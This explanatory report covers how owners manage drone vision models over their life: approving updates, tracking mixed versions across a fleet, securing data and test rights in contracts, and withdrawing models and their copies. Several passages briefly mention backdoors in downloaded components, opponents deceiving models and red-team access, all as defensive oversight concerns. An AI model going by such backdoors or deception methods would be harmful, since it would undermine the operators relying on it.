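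Weekly updates make sense for a model whose mistakes are obvious, or for an owner who labels random frames every week. For a search drone without such labels, faster releases could make things worse. An official could approve the retraining process, the regression tests and the limits on use in advance, so that a routine update only has to pass the tests. A new object class, sensor or mission would still need full approval. This distinction would also give a practical meaning to "substantially" in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

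### Several versions in one fleet

During a staged release, and often long after it, vehicles run different versions of a model because some are in storage or out of radio contact. If 150 drones run a new version with 92% recall and 50 run an old one with 70%, the fleet's average recall is 86.5%. Updating 30 of those 50 raises the average to 89.8%, although neither version has improved. A later rollback would lower the average, which would look like drift.

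Every log entry needs the model's version number, and each version needs its own reference set for drift monitoring. Operators also need the version number, because if one drone marks a truck and another passes over it without marking it, the cause may be a difference in model version rather than viewing angle.

The owner should limit how many model versions may fly at once, perhaps to two, because an opponent needs to deceive only the drone overhead, and old versions remain a weakness. The one advantage of a mixture is that a disguise an opponent has tested on a captured drone may fail against a newer model.

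### Rights to data and tests

An owner can retrain a model only if the contract provides the necessary files. Beck and Plumb expect vendors to deliver models with evaluation datasets for regression tests, and to let the government easily get taxpayer-funded data out of their platforms. Striveworks advertises its Navy work as free of restrictions on models and data, which suggests that vendors see this as a selling point.

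| What the owner needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Labelled training images with their place, date and sensor | A new supplier has to collect and label everything again |
| Full-precision weights, training code and conversion settings | The owner cannot retrain the model or fit it to a new computer |
| A labelled regression test set | The owner cannot tell what an update has broken |
| Permission to attack the model and tell crews the results | The supplier can block or delay a red team |
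| A duty to report and delete copies | Withdrawn versions survive on the supplier's computers |

The owner needs a test set that the supplier never sees, in addition to the supplier's own. Where a platform never releases its images, as in Ukraine, the contract could instead guarantee that the platform will run the owner's regression tests on future versions of the model.

An owner can also become dependent on the software that connects its tools. Joel Meyer of Domino described the company to Axios as "the glue" between the tools in Project AMMO. A single platform saves people from switching between logins and formats, but it could be hard to replace unless the owner can export its models, data and test records. A good check before the final payment is to have a second team retrain the model from the delivered files. The retrained model won't be identical to the original, but its test scores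 should be close.

### Withdrawing a model

An owner should withdraw a model when its approval expires, when no version meets the requirements, or when the vehicle's sensor changes and nobody will pay for new data. Other reasons arise suddenly, such as when someone finds a backdoor in a downloaded component or an opponent finds a reliable way to deceive the model. At approval, the owner should record these triggers and the name of the person who decides, because a unit that depends on a model will find reasons to keep it.

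Stopping new installations of a model does not remove the copies already on drones. Suppose 200 drones received a model package. After the recall, 184 confirm over the radio link that they have deleted it, ten are in storage without power, and six never returned from flights. A technician has to delete the package from the ten in storage before anyone flies them. The owner cannot recall the six missing drones and should assume that an opponent has the weights, which matters if the next model is trained starting from those weights.

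Copies of the withdrawn model also exist on test computers, in backups and at suppliers. Models derived from it can carry the same fault, either because developers continued training from its weights or because it labelled their training images. The bill of materials should identify models trained from its weights, but it will identify those trained on its labels only if it also lists which model labelled which data.

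The owner could give each package an expiry date after which it no longer starts. This would work on drones in storage, but it could disable a sound model during a long mission without a link. A safer design would warn the crew first and block the next take-off instead of stopping the model in flight.

The owner should keep one copy of the withdrawn package in a restricted store, with its training data, test results, red-team findings, limits on use, and a list of the vehicles that carried it and the dates they did so. If a drone missed a survivor in March and the owner withdrew the model in June, investigators can still run the same package on the recorded video. Domino's *Mission success* describes this kind of record for Project AMMO, with a version number for every model, dataset and experiment, and a link from each dataset to the mission that produced it. The owner should also record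 the reason for the withdrawal and add the images that led to it to the regression tests for the next model.
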